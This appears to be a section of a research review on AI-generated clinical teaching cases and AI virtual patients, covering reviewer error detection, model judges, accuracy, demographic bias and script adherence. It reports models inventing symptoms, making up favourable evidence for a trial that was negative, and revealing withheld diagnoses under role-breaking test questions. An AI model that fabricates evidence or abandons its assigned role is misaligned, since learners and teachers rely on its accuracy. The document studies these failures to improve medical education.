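Neither statistic counts factual errors. Suppose three reviewers each give 4 out of 5 for realism to a case that contains a tenfold insulin overdose. Their agreement is perfect despite the error. The scores also don't show whether anyone noticed it, because one reviewer may have deducted a point for the overdose and the other two for stilted dialogue.

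*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that explain discharge plans to simulated patients. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.00 out of 5 for clinical relevance but covered only about 70% of the weighted topics on a checklist. The checklist was somewhat unfair because it penalised conversations with patients who had not had a procedure, but it still revealed gaps that the rating did not.

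Reviewers can avoid the problem by recording each error, as reviewers did in the lead-poisoning project in Chongqing, but they may still disagree about how serious an error is. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which experts agreed only moderately on the type of hallucination and its clinical risk.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

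The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they find. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed the errors in each faulty draft, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

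This was a small simulation in one hospital system, and a teacher looking for mistakes may find more of them than a doctor answering messages. But other studies also show that reviewers miss a lot, especially omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them. In another, twelve radiologists found 62% of missing words on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

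Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A reviewer of teaching cases faces a similar risk, because the draft already contains a treatment plan. Deciding what the patient needs before reading that plan should reduce the risk.

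Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians correcting those notes can check them against what someone said, but reviewers of a generated case have no such original because the patient is fictional.

Experiments testing whether nurse educators catch planted errors are hard to find. *Can AI Write MCQs?* instead tested whether nurse educators could tell ChatGPT's exam questions from a colleague's. They were right 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had already screened and refined the generated questions, so the result does not show that the educators would have missed errors. It does suggest that educators cannot rely on a machine-like style to identify questions that need a closer look.

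### How much do extra reviewers help?

More reviewers catch more errors, provided they notice different ones. If each of three reviewers independently catches 70% of errors, then out of every 100 errors, 30 remain after the first review, 9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. If each catches only a third, as the doctors did in the study by Biro and colleagues, about 30 remain after all three reviews.

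More errors survive when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors involve a recent guideline change that none of the three reviewers has heard of, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the other 80. Each still catches 70 errors in total, but about 20 survive instead of fewer than three. A pharmacist who knows the new guideline could find most of the remaining errors, while a fourth reviewer with the same training would find very few.

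The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects how many flawed cases reach students. If three independent reviewers each had a 70% chance of spotting a serious error, requiring unanimous approval would stop 97% of cases containing one such error. Requiring only majority approval would stop 78%, because a case would pass even if one reviewer objected. However, if each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound case in ten, requiring unanimous approval would also send back 27% of sound cases.

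### How long does review take?

Few studies have timed the review of teaching cases. Each reviewer in the Chongqing project needed about 19 minutes per draft. Clinical documents are usually shorter, and *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note.

It is uncertain whether editing takes less time than writing, even for short messages. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in a study at New York University. Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there compared generated replies with real ones, analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing drafts than writing the replies themselves. Time alone is also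 a poor measure of efficiency, because a reviewer who overlooks errors finishes sooner.

### Using a second model as judge

A model judge is a second AI model that uses written criteria to score a text or look for faults in it. It costs little and can check far more cases than a teacher could. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges published up to February 2026. In the 13 studies with comparable figures for raw agreement, judges and experts agreed 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In ten studies, the median kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.78.

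These figures probably overstate how well the judges would find errors in a case. In one of the studies, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators about unaltered medical concepts (kappa 0.78) but poorly about those the researchers had altered (0.24). Measured agreement also depends on which experts a judge is compared with. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

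AI judges from different companies also disagree with one another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini score answers to clinical cases, and none of them matched the agreement among physicians on all five tasks. GPT-5 was the most generous judge on one set of cases, yet it scored another set 15 points lower than physicians did. The paper found no systematic tendency for judges to favour their own model's answers. However, Li and colleagues warn that a judge may overlook errors made by a model from the same family, because both may lack the same knowledge. This could happen even when the judge is impartial.

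*DischargeBench* includes one of the more detailed comparisons between a judge and physicians. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and three physicians labelled the same material without seeing its verdicts. The table gives kappa values:

| Question | Physicians with one another | Judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Did the conversation cover this topic? | 0.69 | 0.60 |
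| Did the simulated patient answer correctly afterwards? | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Does the patient's discharge note support this claim? | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Is this claim clinically appropriate? | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The judge agreed more closely with the physicians when it compared a claim with the note than when it assessed whether the claim was good medicine. Of 35 claims that the judge labelled harmful, the physicians confirmed 17 as harmful. They also rated as harmful 4 of 30 claims that the note did not address and the judge had labelled appropriate. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge overstates harm more often than it misses it, so their published rates of harmful advice are probably too high.

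That conclusion is doubtful because harmful claims are rare. Suppose a judge labels 10 of 1,000 claims harmful, and five of those labels are wrong. If it also misses harm in just 2% of the other 990 claims, about 25 claims are harmful, compared with the 10 reported. The miss rate in the small sample was 13%.

Adding more judges does not reliably help. Jang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, which agreed with physicians about conversation quality no better than Gemma did. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four judges on 50 answers. Requiring all four to approve an answer reduced overly lenient verdicts from 16 under a looser voting rule to 8 or 9, but one judge, Grok, did about as well alone. Agreement also shows only that the judges are consistent, since all four can be wrong in the same way.

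The main weakness of model judges is that they often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted fault. They gave a GPT-family judge the consultation transcript and tried eight ways of instructing it. The judge scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%). Telling the judge to look for missing information helped only slightly, and so did asking it eight times.

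*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from an earlier test, in which the model OpenBioLLM-70B matched human annotators on 89% of judgements about missing content. But this is raw agreement, which can be high simply because most answers have nothing important missing.

Fox and colleagues got better results when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. The more sensitive version of this method correctly flagged 37% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of sound ones. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 85% of those with a confirmed omission and 44% of those with no known fault. Some flags in this second group may have been correct, because nobody had established that the notes were complete.

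A teacher could adapt the method by listing what students need to know for each decision. The judge would then answer a specific question, such as whether stage 2 gives a respiratory rate before students decide whether to give more morphine. Fox and colleagues did not test teaching cases, and the list would help only with omissions the teacher anticipated.

A trusted source text also gives the judge something definite to check against. Li and colleagues cite one judge that compared statements in hospital summaries with patient records and agreed with experts 89% of the time, and another that rated mental health counselling and agreed 73% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways, so the source text may not explain the whole gap. Only 6 of the 134 studies had the judge retrieve reference material.

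If a school uses both human reviewers and a model judge, the reviewers should record their findings before they see the model's report. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the system showed visual explanations for its advice.

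## How accurate are the cases that models write?

Experts usually find generated cases believable and mostly correct, but they also find wrong drug doses, contradictions and missing details. There is no single error rate because reviewers in most studies give an overall rating instead of listing mistakes. Even a careful comparison of 50 cases from five platforms did not fully establish how accurate the cases were.

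### Fifty geriatric cases from five platforms

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Geriatric Case Studies for Interprofessional Education* (January 2026), Ruggiano, Sahoo and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok for ten geriatric cases each. They used paid subscriptions in late 2024 (the paper gives both November and December) and don't report the model versions. Their plain prompt specified simulation teaching with medical, nursing and social work students, but not a diagnosis, a setting or what the students already knew. They requested each of the 50 cases separately because the platforms had written fuller cases that way in trials.

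Six of the researchers rated the cases without knowing which platform had written them, with three reviewers per case. They used the SSET, which scores each item from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores:

| Platform | Objectives | Clinical context | Critical actions | Patient states | Equipment | Debriefing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.22 | 3.89 | 3.71 | 3.28 | 1.78 | 2.74 | 3.27 |
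| Claude | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.50 | 1.58 | 1.70 | 2.91 |
| Gemini | 3.30 | 3.15 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 2.37 |
| Copilot | 3.32 | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 2.23 |
| Grok | 2.15 | 2.52 | 1.90 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| All five | 3.35 | 3.22 | 2.91 | 2.56 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 2.48 |

Grok came last mainly because several of its cases were incomplete. One ended mid-sentence, just before the reason for the patient's visit.

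Three averages in the table are below 1, although 1 is the lowest mark on the scale. The paper doesn't explain this, but the team probably counted missing parts as zero. If so, the scores measure completeness as much as quality, and a complete case with a wrong dose could outscore an accurate one that lacks an equipment list. The prompt didn't ask for equipment or a debriefing plan, so the low scores for those parts show only what the platforms leave out by default. Debriefing plans alone account for about half of ChatGPT's lead over Claude. Reviewers were least willing to use Copilot's cases, even though Grok's scored lower.

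The reviewers rated clinical accuracy separately, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 4 (highly accurate). The paper gives no figures for these ratings and reports only that reviewers found the information in most cases generally accurate and in line with best practice. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 50 cases contained an error, how serious the errors were, or whether one platform was more accurate than another. The study also had no teacher-written cases for comparison.

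The reviewers found some details unrealistic. In one Claude case, a man called George Hawkins comes to the clinic complaining of forgetfulness, and reviewers thought a caregiver would have reported it. This is debatable, because people in the early stages of memory loss do sometimes raise it themselves. A Grok case is more worrying for nursing students, who are asked to plan home safety for a woman with a hip fracture who lives alone and has mild cognitive impairment. A reviewer objected that such a patient would not go straight home, and that a single screening test was not enough to establish the impairment.

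A passage that the paper presents as a good example of how a scenario can progress may also contain an error. Claude wrote it for a case about a Mr Walter Freemen, but the family meeting is with a Mrs Evelyn Chen and her husband. Either the model switched patients or the researchers mixed up two cases, and the paper doesn't mention the change.

### What reviewers find when they look for errors

An early test of ChatGPT, published in 2023, found more serious mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Simulationists*, Rodgers, Needler and colleagues had it write two simulation scenarios, one part at a time. According to Ruggiano and colleagues' summary, reviewers liked the learning objectives, the role descriptions and especially the debriefing material, but they also found wrong drug doses, inaccurate references and objectives too advanced for the learners. Two scenarios from a newly released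 chatbot can't establish an error rate, but they do show that a well-organised scenario can still contain a wrong drug dose.

A much larger study found the same pattern in four later models. Farrag, El-Zeiny and Ali (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, analysed 103 sessions in which pharmacy students at Cairo University worked through a leukaemia case with a model. The sessions took place in March and April 2025 and used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek V2. The model invented the patient, asked the questions and gave the feedback, following a detailed prompt that specialists had written. Three experts then assessed each session:

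| Criterion | Sessions that passed |
|---|---|
| Believable patient story | 97% |
| Instructional design | 83% |
| Clinical reasoning | 82% |
| Agreement with guidelines | 66% |
| Correct drug treatment | 60% |
| Clinical accuracy and safety as a whole | 58% |

Cases with believable patients could still contain the wrong treatment. In one session, the model recommended a drug for a different type of leukaemia from the patient's. In others, it gave allopurinol and rasburicase, two drugs that lower uric acid, at the same time. In one case, the model wrote that hydroxyurea was not indicated, but later reported that the patient's white cell count had fallen after hydroxyurea treatment. In nine sessions, the model made up evidence, including favourable results for a real trial that had been negative.

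Accuracy also depended on the disease. Half of the sessions on acute myeloid leukaemia passed on accuracy and safety, compared with two-thirds of those on chronic myeloid leukaemia, where treatment is simpler. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek, which met all the criteria in 11 of 13 chronic cases but only 1 of 10 acute ones. Good results on one topic therefore give a teacher little evidence of how a model will do on another.

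These pass rates may understate how accurate models are on ordinary nursing cases. Leukaemia treatment is a specialist subject that changes quickly, and a session failed if it missed any one of four accuracy criteria. The experts also judged the sessions against guidelines from 2017 and 2022, so they may have marked some newer advice as wrong. All three experts co-wrote the study and knew which model had produced each session. In the wider literature, Zouakia and colleagues found that experts often judged generated material accurate, particularly for common conditions.

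Few studies count the errors in each case. The clearest counts come from the lead-poisoning project in Chongqing, where Su and colleagues found about four wrong values, contradictions or implausible events per draft. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* gives a much lower figure, citing a study by Zhang and colleagues that found hallucinations in 16.67% of cases. These were contradictions between the description of a scan and the reasoning about the diagnosis. Published error rates depend on what reviewers count, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The Chongqing figure includes every faulty threshold and implausible event, while the other covers only hallucinations.

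Few studies have examined nursing cases. Only 7 of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed concerned nursing, and most of these dealt with simulation scenarios. Five of the seven reported incomplete histories or missing clinical details, and two reported errors in treatment. One of those two used ChatGPT to write material on burn care for Amish patients, and the review also lists it among studies whose cases were too generic or stereotyped. Missing details may therefore be more common than treatment errors in nursing cases, and human reviewers and model judges tend to overlook such omissions.

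### High ratings for small sets of cases

Some studies that measured qualities other than accuracy report much more favourable results. In *The Usability of Neurological Occupational Therapy Case Studies Generated by ChatGPT*, Lee and Park (2025) had GPT-3.5 write five cases, four about stroke and one about spinal cord injury. Ten occupational therapy experts, half professors and half clinicians, gave the cases average scores of 4.22 out of 5 for realism, 4.56 for completeness of information and 4.44 for educational value. Several said the patients resembled those they saw at work.

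Lee and Park didn't ask the experts to rate factual accuracy or list errors, and they had no human-written cases for comparison. They also told the experts beforehand that ChatGPT had written the cases, which could have made the experts more critical or more easily impressed. The results show that an old model could write five cases that specialists liked after the researchers had refined the prompt, but not how often the same prompt would produce a bad case.

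A randomized study in Thessaloniki, Greece, used a newer model and did include a human-written case. Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026) studied how students rate virtual cardiology patients, comparing a case that GPT-5 wrote in September 2025 with one by a team of clinicians. Both cases covered acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage or narrowing of the heart's arteries, and had 16 decision points. Two senior professors from the clinicians' team reviewed the GPT-5 draft twice and had the model correct it through further prompts rather than rewriting it by hand.

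In October 2025, 131 fifth-year medical students completed one of the two cases on their phones without knowing that AI had written one of them. They then rated it on a 5-point scale:

| Students' ratings | GPT-5 case (67 students) | Clinicians' case (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and validity | 4.11 | 3.81 |
| Mental effort | 3.03 | 3.67 |
| Own learning | 3.86 | 3.64 |
| Engagement and satisfaction | 4.28 | 4.16 |

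The differences in realism and mental effort are too large to be plausibly due to chance, the difference in learning is borderline, and the difference in engagement could easily be due to chance. However, randomizing students doesn't make up for having only one case of each kind. The clinicians' case included electrocardiograms and images of the heart's arteries, while the GPT-5 case relied on scenario pictures, a chest X-ray and monitor readings. The GPT-5 case may have seemed less demanding because it was clearer or because it was easier.

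More importantly, no independent expert rated the accuracy of the finished cases, and students are poor judges of it. In the Cairo study, students whose sessions failed expert review were about as satisfied as those whose sessions passed. Bantidos and colleagues themselves present their results as evidence that students accept such cases. They estimated afterwards, without having logged anyone's hours, that the GPT-5 case took half a day, compared with a full day and two afternoons for the clinicians' case.

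### Differences between platforms and the lack of tests on newer models

Studies disagree about which platform writes the most accurate cases. ChatGPT came first in the comparison of geriatric cases, but GPT-4o came last in the Cairo study, where 38% of its sessions passed for accuracy and safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best there with 77%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro with 69% and DeepSeek V2 with 52%. Each model handled only 22 to 29 sessions, and the differences in overall pass rates could be due to chance.

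Rankings also depend on the task and the language. Zouakia and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek on Turkish-language scenarios. Experts praised the language of the Turkish scenarios, but studies of Japanese cases from older ChatGPT models found grammatical mistakes and occasional words from other languages. In the review's comparisons, no model wrote flawless cases or was consistently best.

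Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that are no longer current. In the literature up to May 2026, Zouakia and colleagues found only two studies that used a GPT-5 model, and both used it to write assessment items rather than full patient cases. The Thessaloniki case is therefore one of the few from a GPT-5 model, and no count of the errors in its first draft was published. Tests of cases written by models released in 2026 are hard to find. Newer models may well make fewer factual errors, but the published studies don't show how many fewer. A school could get a better idea by having the model it uses write ten cases on the school's own topics and recording every correction.

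### Who appears in generated cases and who is missing

Even if every case is accurate, the set as a whole can give students a distorted picture of patients. Ruggiano and colleagues recorded the background of all 50 patients in the geriatric cases, 26 women and 24 men from a range of ethnic groups. None was American Indian, Alaska Native or Native Hawaiian. No case identified a patient as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, or as an undocumented immigrant, and none addressed COVID-19. Almost all the cases took place in hospitals, clinics or other care facilities, although one Gemini case suggested a simulated home visit. The shortage of home settings is a notable gap because many nursing students will care for older people at home.

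Some of these absences could be due to chance. A group that makes up 1% of older patients would be missing from 50 randomly chosen cases about 60% of the time. But chance doesn't explain why so many cases lacked social details. Household income was missing from 46 cases, religion from 45 and the way the patient paid for care from 30. Reviewers pointed out that these circumstances affect patients' decisions about treatment. Without such details, students can't work out, for example, that a man has stopped taking his tablets because he can't afford them.

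The reviewers did not notice racial or gender stereotypes in the individual cases, but such stereotypes are easier to see when a model writes many cases of the same disease. Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write cases in this way for a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Zouakia and colleagues' summary, the mix of patients differed substantially from the people who actually have each disease, and the model often overrepresented the groups stereotypically associated with it. If nearly every practice patient with a disease belongs to one group, students may treat membership of that group as a symptom and overlook the disease in everyone else.

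Later models have the same problem. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (May 2026) examined 36,000 short cases from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. For all 18 diseases, the racial mix of the patients differed significantly from US statistics. The median excess of Black patients was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, and both models typically produced too few White, Hispanic and Asian patients. The intermediate steps evidently did not correct the imbalance, although these models also have successors now.

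The direction of the bias varies between countries and models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B written by three Chinese models. Compared with national data, the patients were too often male, Han Chinese, highly educated and well paid. In one model's hypertension cases, 79.2% of patients were men, compared with 42.4% in the national data. Students trained on these cases would get little practice with poorer patients, whose circumstances often make treatment harder to follow.

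*Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) compared British patients generated by two older GPT models, 250 from each, with the 2021 census for England and Wales. The generated patients differed from the census in age, sex and ethnicity, and the models left out very young and older people. The result for ethnicity is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the patients' names. A census is also an imperfect standard for a group of patients, but older people need more care than average, so their absence looks worse than the census comparison suggests.

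It is also unclear whether a teaching set should match the real population. A set of 20 cases that did would include few or no patients from small groups, and a teacher may want more of them so that students learn, for example, how a rash looks on different skin tones. A model's imbalance serves no such purpose, because it only follows patterns in its training.

Repetition can be a problem in the medical details too. In the Cairo study, every patient with acute leukaemia was between 42 and 47 years old and had the same symptoms, weight loss and a feeling of fullness after small meals. All the patients with chronic leukaemia were in its early, stable phase. A class could study a dozen such cases without seeing an elderly patient with acute leukaemia or one whose chronic disease had become acute.

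### What a more specific prompt can fix

Some of these faults come from vague requests. After their main study, Ruggiano and colleagues asked Claude for one more case and told it to cover the elements of the SSET and meet American accreditation standards for social work. The new case had sections for critical actions, patient states and equipment, and it linked questions for students to specific standards. Nobody scored it, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Naming the rating form in the prompt would probably raise the score on that form without making the clinical facts more accurate.

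Lee and Park needed four versions of their prompt to get a usable patient history. The first produced too little background, and adding general categories such as the patient's social situation and motivation barely helped. When they gave concrete examples, such as stairs at home, the model included the details but presented them as a checklist. The cases read naturally only after Lee and Park asked for a continuous story. Revising prompts this way suits problems that a teacher can see in the draft.

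Wrong doses and outdated thresholds are harder to fix in this way. The specialists in Cairo wrote a prompt that named the relevant guidelines, prohibited material from related diseases and required consistency checks, but 43 of the 103 sessions still failed for accuracy and safety. Four of the 50 sessions on acute leukaemia included material from other conditions. Farrag and colleagues did not test a simpler prompt, so the detailed one may have prevented many other errors.

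However, Zouakia and colleagues list the Cairo study among those that gave the model no reference material, so the models had instructions to follow the guidelines but apparently not the guidelines' text. Naming a standard did not prevent wrong thresholds in the Chongqing drafts either. Supplying the text is probably more effective. In one project that Zouakia and colleagues describe, the system retrieved medical information before writing each case, and a second AI component criticised the draft. The cases scored between 9.59 and 10 out of 10 for accuracy, but it is unclear how many experts scored how many cases.

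Specific requests can also change who appears in the cases. In one study the review cites, explicit criteria for inclusiveness seemed to produce more diverse material. Letting the model choose is less reliable. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Andrew and Montalbano (2025) found that ChatGPT's first cases assigned race in highly stereotyped ways, and then had it prompt itself. According to Zouakia and colleagues, this changed the mix of patients but did not bring it closer to the real distribution of disease. Requests for diversity can also cause new mistakes, such as patients whose names don't fit their stated ethnic background.

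## How faithfully do AI virtual patients play their part?

Teachers can correct a written case before class, but they can't do the same with a virtual patient's replies, and a student may act on a wrong answer before a teacher sees it. Approving the script in advance helps, but the model can still depart from it. The same question can also get different answers, because each reply is partly random and depends on the conversation so far. One student may be told that the patient has a cough, and the next that she doesn't.

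### The parts of a virtual patient

Most systems send the model a long set of instructions along with each question. The main part is an illness script, a structured summary of the patient's symptoms, history, medicines and circumstances, which comes from a teacher or a patient record. No script covers everything a student might ask, so developers have to decide how the model should handle the gaps. The model can harmlessly invent a hobby, but an invented allergy could change the treatment. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, used separate labels for symptoms the patient doesn't have and facts the patient doesn't know. When the source didn't contain the answer, they told the model to make up a relevant one. In *Writing the Patient Concept*, a guide to one commercial simulator, Székely warns that the AI will fill any gap in the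 script and may do so inconsistently.

Persona instructions describe how the patient behaves. *PatientSim* (2025) varies personality, language proficiency, recall of medical history and confusion, which gives 37 combinations. These instructions can conflict with the script. *VeriSim* (2026) warns that a model told to play a patient with memory loss might invent a false timeline instead of failing to remember. In tests for *Baichuan-M2* (2025), adding psychological detail to a patient played by DeepSeek-V3 made the simulated patient less faithful to the record and more likely to reveal irrelevant private information.

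Disclosure rules set what the patient reveals and when. In a simple version, the patient begins with the main complaint and mentions other symptoms only if the student asks. Models often break this rule. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the two most common problems with simulated patients.

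A language model doesn't store earlier messages, so the software has to resend them with each new one. When a conversation is long, the software often shortens the history to save space. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models using software that sent the ten latest messages and a summary of the patient's state, which it refreshed every four questions. If the virtual patient makes up a detail that the summary leaves out, a later answer can contradict it.

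Some virtual patients can also move. Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback*, gave the model a list of permitted actions, such as speaking or raising an arm. An animated figure performs the action, and the software records the arm's new position for the model to use in its next reply. Such lists are limited, and a systematic review, *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*, describes a nursing system whose patient with appendicitis could not lift his clothes or turn over, which rules out much of an abdominal examination.

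Voigt and colleagues added a separate tutor that gives hints and scores the student. Its instructions contain the transcript and the marking checklist. The patient's instructions omit the checklist, so the patient can't reveal it. However, the tutor may judge a student unfairly if the patient has departed from the script.

### Four failures in one conversation

Margaret Doyle, the invented patient with low blood glucose from the earlier prompt, might have a script that says she took her insulin, ate two bites of toast, feels shaky and sweaty, and has the same hip pain as yesterday. The script doesn't mention her chest, and it includes an instruction to the model not to name the problem.

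A student asks an AI virtual patient how she is feeling, and she replies, "Shaky and sweaty. I think I'm having a hypo." When the student asks about breakfast, she says she managed two bites of toast. The student asks if anything else is bothering her, and she mentions a tight chest. The student says, "Your hip is much worse today, isn't it?" and she agrees. A few questions later, the student asks again what she has eaten, and she describes a full bowl of porridge.

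Her first reply volunteers the diagnosis, so the student no longer has to work out why she is unwell. The tight chest is an invented symptom, and a tutor working from the script could mark a student's sensible request for an electrocardiogram as irrelevant. She rewards a leading question by agreeing that her hip is worse, which suggests a complication she doesn't have. Her mention of porridge contradicts her earlier answer and hides an important clue, because taking insulin without food explains her low glucose.

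Real patients also forget, contradict themselves and agree with nurses out of politeness. If a teacher wants students to practise with such a patient, the script should include this behaviour so that the debriefing can address it.

### How often replies depart from the script

The most useful figures for nursing come from Hong Kong. *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education* (Chan, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage game in which GPT-4o plays emergency patients who speak Cantonese. The researchers first used it in tutorials in February 2025 and then spent seven months improving it. They tested both the original and the improved version with 25 questions about two patients, asking every question in five fresh sessions. The original contradicted the script or added clinically important information in 78 of 125 replies (62%), compared with 21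 of 125 (17%) for the improved version.

| Main fault in the reply | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Answered as a nurse, doctor or assistant | 17 | 2 |
| Contradicted a symptom in the script | 16 | 4 |
| Added a symptom | 11 | 6 |
| Changed the timeline | 9 | 5 |
| Changed the travel or medical history | 7 | 4 |
| Revealed hidden information, such as the diagnosis | 7 | 0 |
| Added details about the setting | 6 | 0 |
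| Mistook a question for a request for hidden information | 5 | 0 |

Both versions used the same GPT-4o model, so the improvement came from the set-up. Chan and colleagues put more of the case into the prompt, added sample dialogues, prohibited the model from leaving its role, improved its memory of the conversation and made its choice of words less random. They made these changes together, so the test can't show which ones mattered most.

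Ordinary conversations probably contain fewer errors than these figures suggest, because some of the questions were deliberate attempts to make the patient drop its role or reveal hidden information. In an earlier test with 50 questions about patients' histories and symptoms, 45 of GPT-4o's replies fully matched the script. However, the two raters were the lead developer and an investigator who had worked on the fixes, so they were not independent.

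Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues found far fewer errors with GPT-4o. Two clinical educators checked 1,094 replies from 21 conversations and found invented or false information in an average of 2.8% of them. Missing information and inappropriate repetition each affected about 0.3%. But the conversations averaged 52 replies, so about one and a half replies per conversation contained invented or false information. If these errors were spread at random, roughly three-quarters of conversations would contain at least one.

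The questions in that study came word for word from recorded interviews, so no student could question the patient further about a doubtful answer. The educators also counted only departures from the script that could lead to a wrong diagnosis, and they may not have counted answers the model was prompted to make up.

A virtual patient can get nearly every fact right and still reveal information it should withhold. In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) ran 100 ten-question interviews with a Japanese-speaking patient played by GPT-4o mini. The patient scored 0.947 out of 1 for giving the expected facts correctly, but it disclosed forbidden information, such as a diagnosis or test result, an average of 0.60 times per interview, even though the questions were ordinary. Harada scored the replies by matching text patterns, so a human reader might count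 somewhat differently.

Newer systems score high on accuracy, but the measures leave out some errors. For *TeleMedBench* (2026), three AI judges rated a patient played by Gemini 3.8 Flash as 97.9% to 99.5% accurate. They assessed only statements they could compare with the patient's record, so a new symptom that the record does not mention might not count as an error. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked 32 consultations and found 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the record. Greetings and small talk counted as consistent, which raises the figure. In both projects, AI models playing doctors asked the questions, and students may ask less predictable ones.

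### Why passing for a human does not show accuracy

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues also ran a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's words from a person's. They showed 50 psychology undergraduates 20 short dialogues, half with a human patient and half with a virtual one. The students correctly identified 42% of the virtual patient's dialogues, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

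This result is less impressive than it sounds. The students tended to answer "human" whatever they read, which largely explains why they also recognised 81% of the human dialogues. Half the students received a hint that computers write more formally and use fewer fillers such as "um". Those without the hint judged 68% of the virtual patient's dialogues and 78% of the human ones to be human, an overall accuracy of 55%, slightly better than chance. Those with the hint were 68% accurate.

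The human patients were also played by resident doctors rather than real patients. According to the paper's abstract, the 44 virtual patients covered 17 clinical categories, but according to its methods section, all 44 had respiratory conditions. The results are also not recent, because the researchers had already presented the paper at a workshop in 2025, and GPT-4o is older still.

A perfect score on this test would not show that the clinical content was right, because the students never saw the scripts and couldn't know what the patient should have said. In one of the paper's examples, the patient's mother had a heart attack in the script, but the virtual patient said both parents had. The two answers sound equally human, but the second could change the assessment of the patient's own risk.

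Automated comparisons have a similar weakness. The same study reports an average similarity of 0.871 between the virtual and human replies, based on a language model's numerical representations of their meaning. Such measures can rate "there is blood in my phlegm" and "there is no blood in my phlegm" as similar.

In the later comparison of ten models, no model was the most humanlike on every measure. The doctors playing patients averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o was close at 11.8, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 and the older Mixtral 8x7B 89.7. Every model used fewer fillers and hesitations than the humans and stuck more closely to the question. This matters because real patients digress, and students need practice in bringing them back to the question. The researchers caution that resemblance to human dialogue is not evidence of clinical correctness or suitability for teaching.

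Expert ratings of realism need the same caution. Voigt and colleagues had 18 people try their system, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, in a ten-minute examination of the arms. Eight were experienced physicians, four were medical assistants and six were medical students. They gave the virtual patient an average of 4.38 out of 5 and the tutor 4.33. Conversation scored highest (4.78), and the patient's reactions to the student's actions scored lowest (4.11). They rated only one scenario, and nobody counted factual errors.

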